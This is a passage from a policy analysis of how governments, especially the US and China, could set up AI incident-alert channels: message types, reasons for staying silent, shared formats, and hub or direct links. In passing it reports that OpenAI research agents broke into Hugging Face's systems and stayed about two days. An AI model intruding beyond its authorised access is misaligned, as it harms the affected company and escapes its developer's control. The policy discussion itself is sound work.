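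Each government first has to name its contacts. For the United States, Karson and Koh suggest the State Department, with technical help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main point of contact with AI developers. China's foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates AI there. Karson and Koh prefer civilian agencies because military contacts tend to be disrupted first when relations worsen. Each side would need at least two officers reachable at any hour, one of whom can read a technical log.

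The officers also need to agree on what they can send. Five types of message would probably be enough:

| Message | When to send it | Expected reply |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | One of the sender's AI systems has caused harm in the other country, or may do so | Receipt within minutes; a response from an official within a day |
| Question | The sender sees an incident but does not know whose system is involved | "Yes", "no" or "still checking" within a day |
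| Update | An important fact has changed | Receipt |
| Closure | The danger has passed or never existed | Receipt |
| Test | On an agreed schedule, and sometimes without warning | Receipt and the duty officer's name |

The question matters because Bessent described a channel for incidents involving the sender's own models. When Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, the US government could not have sent such a notice, because nobody yet knew that the agents were American. US officials might have wondered whether a Chinese laboratory was responsible. With an agreed form for questions, they could have asked Beijing without accusing it. Four days later they would have had to explain that the agents belonged to OpenAI, which would have been embarrassing but much safer than leaving the suspicion unresolved.

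An acknowledgement should confirm only that somebody has received the message. If replying also implied accepting the facts, officials would want approval from their superiors first. According to Karson and Koh, Beijing did not answer American calls on the hotline between the two capitals after the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after two military aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001. A separate defence telephone line requires 48 hours' notice for a call, about as long as the agents spent inside Hugging Face's systems.

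Regular tests show whether the equipment works and whether anyone is on duty. Operators of the Cold War teleprinter hotline between Washington and Moscow exchanged test messages every hour. An AI channel could probably manage with a daily automatic test and a monthly one that requires a person to reply. Karson and Koh also want routine exchanges outside emergencies, which could cover cases like the July breach. That breach may not have met their threshold of a danger to life or property that needs an urgent, large-scale response.

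Tests and routine exchanges cannot stop a government from closing the channel during a dispute. Conditions in 2026 were unusually good. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) reports a speech in which Bessent said that Trump and Xi had never met so often in a single year. A written rule that the channel stays open during disputes would make closing it more visible, but neither side could enforce the rule.

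### Why a government might stay silent

A government may not want to reveal what its country's AI can do. A full notice to Beijing about the July breach would have described the methods of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Chinese officials would have learned a good deal about what unreleased American models can do, and perhaps about how American investigators trace an intrusion. The sender can reveal less by describing effects instead of methods. To block an agent, a recipient needs to know which accounts and internet addresses it is using, but doesn't need to know how the laboratory trained it.

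Governments also dislike admitting fault. A notice could support a claim for compensation, and the Paris Declaration may add to that worry because its signatories want laws to clarify who is responsible for large-scale cross-border damage. The political harm may be even greater. The US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to AI chips the same week as the Shenzhen meeting. A Chinese official who knew of an escape might reasonably expect Washington to use it as an argument for further restrictions. Politicians could still quote a notice even if the two governments agreed that it was not an admission of liability.

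The most serious objection is that the recipient could exploit the details in an alert. When OpenAI told JFrog on 6 July about the flaw in its package service, other JFrog customers were presumably still running the faulty version. If the US government had sent Beijing the same technical report that day, Chinese intelligence could have used it against those customers. China would have the same worry about American intelligence. Withholding the method of attack until a fix is available would help, but an attacker could still learn where to look from the product's name alone.

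Sometimes a government will have no alert to send because its own companies have not reported the incident to it. Karson and Koh accept that domestic reporting is underdeveloped in both countries, but they would still start building a channel now because it takes time.

A government will probably report most readily when the other government is likely to find out anyway or when it needs the other's help. These conditions cover many of the cases where a warning is useful, because an AI agent that breaks into a foreign company usually leaves traces there. An alert channel would be least reliable for a dangerous near miss inside a laboratory, because outsiders cannot see it.

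### One format for separate channels

Governments that would never put their incident records in a shared database can still describe incidents in a common format. If the US–China channel, a group formed under the Paris Declaration and Wong's pilot all used the record format that ISO is developing, each government would keep its own records and decide what to send through each channel. American officials could send Beijing only the core facts and send allies the technical annexes as well. A Dutch official who received a notice from France could, with permission, forward it to Singapore without rewriting it.

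Karson and Koh also want a shared notification template, and suggest that the two countries draw on the OECD's framework, the AI Incident Database and a classification of AI harms from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The White House reported that both countries had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but Xinhua's announcement the next day used "artificial intelligence" throughout. Numbered severity levels can cause worse confusion, because China's emergency plans generally rank events from level I, the most serious, down to level IV, while level 1 is the least serious on Gomez and colleagues' scale for AI incidents. An official told only that an incident was "level 1" could mistake a minor incident for a very serious one, or the reverse.

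Governments can share a severity scale without agreeing on how to respond to each level. China might report any level 4 incident to its cabinet, while Canada might report it to a response team. They only need to mean the same thing by "level 4", which they could check by separately rating the same ten invented cases and comparing the results.

When alerts travel through separate channels, one report can arrive by three routes and look like three independent confirmations. Every copy should therefore keep the original incident number and the name of the first sender. Corrections also have to follow the same routes as the original report, so each government needs a list of everyone it forwarded the report to.

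Without a shared database, nobody sees all the incidents, and a pattern across countries may go unnoticed. Governments could reduce this risk by exchanging monthly incident counts by type and severity, which reveal little about any one case. They would still miss some connections between incidents that an analyst with the full records would find.

### Thirty-six links or nine

Common formats make messages easier to read, but governments still need links to send them over. Connecting every pair of *n* governments directly takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 links. The nine governments that signed the Paris Declaration would need 36, or nine if they all connected to one hub instead.

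| Group | Direct links | Links to one hub |
|---|---|---|
| Nine Paris governments | 36 | 9 |
| The same governments and the nine companies | 153 | 18 |
| 20 countries and the European Commission, as in the Call for Control | 210 | 21 |
| The ITU's 194 members | 18,721 | 194 |

If officials tested every link four times a year, the nine governments would run 144 tests with direct links and 36 with a hub. With direct links, Sierra Leone would have to keep eight sets of contacts up to date instead of one, which is a burden for a small team. A tenth government would need nine new direct links but only one link to a hub.

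The group may not need all 36 links. Only three of the nine governments (Canada, France and the United Kingdom) have a company from their own country among the signatories. If every alert started or ended with one of those three, 21 links would be enough, with three among themselves and 18 to the other six. But Wong's proposal is based on the idea that any country using AI may notice a failure first, in which case the links between the other six matter too.

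If nine governments rely on a single hub and it fails, all 36 pairs lose contact at once, whereas the failure of a direct link cuts off only one pair, and a third government can pass messages between them. The hub's staff also see who is warning whom, which a suspicious government may find unacceptable even if the staff cannot read the messages.

The best arrangement is probably a hub for most countries, with a few direct links where distrust or urgency justifies them. The United States and China would be the obvious pair for a direct link, since neither is likely to send its most sensitive notices through an office that the other might influence. If both routes used the same format, either country could still send a less detailed version to the hub.

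### Small groups or universal membership

Karson and Koh favour a two-member channel because the United States and China lead in advanced AI, and because more parties would be harder to coordinate and would bring competing political aims. A small group can also start sooner and correct its mistakes before many others depend on it. Wong similarly argues for beginning with interested countries, which CNA's *Interested parties, countries can come together to launch AI incident reporting pilot* (2026) summarises as a "practical and flexible approach". Universal rules are also unlikely for now. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global regulation of AI while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

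The case for universal membership starts with the countries that use advanced AI but do not build it. Their hospitals, banks and ministries run foreign models they cannot inspect, and their governments often have no legal power over the developers. In October 2026, officials from Singapore and several other countries asked AI companies for more transparency and early warning of threats (AsiaOne, *Govt seeking co-operation with frontier AI firms on transparency and early warning*, 2026). According to Ng's *Singapore International Cyber Week* (2026), they asked Anthropic and OpenAI for faster reporting of AI-driven cyberattacks at a closed-door meeting. Singapore is rich and well connected. If its ministers have to ask for warnings in private meetings, a poorer country has even less chance of getting them.

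These countries can also contribute useful reports, because a fault may appear first in a language or public service that the developer never tested. A group limited to developer countries would miss such reports, or receive them late through the company responsible.

Small groups can also become rival blocs. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington had sought AI talks because it feared losing ground after China formed partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South. If governments see incident reporting as part of that contest, some may feel that joining one group means taking sides.

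Wong has argued for both approaches. On 12 October he called for an independent global watchdog that could audit AI systems and gradually tighten requirements (Zaidi, 2026, *PM Wong calls for an independent global body to oversee AI policies*). He proposed his voluntary pilot 16 days later. The two proposals are compatible if the pilot comes first, and incident reporting is a reasonable place to begin. Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state in Singapore, expects countries to find common ground on incident reporting even where their AI rules differ (Lee, 2026, *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*).

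Separating membership from the right to receive warnings would resolve much of the disagreement. A small group could exchange confidential reports among its members and send basic alerts to every country from the first day. It should also accept reports from non-members and publish its requirements for joining. Countries outside the group would still have no say in its definitions, so the group should set a date for reviewing those definitions with a wider range of governments.

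Even "universal" bodies leave some people out. Taiwan belongs to neither the ITU nor the WHO, and it was not on OpenAI's list of partners. 林 suggests that Taiwanese institutions use their contracts instead. Before connecting an AI system to important work, a hospital or bank can require the supplier to state which failures it tested for, which incidents it will report and how quickly, and who has the authority to pause the system.
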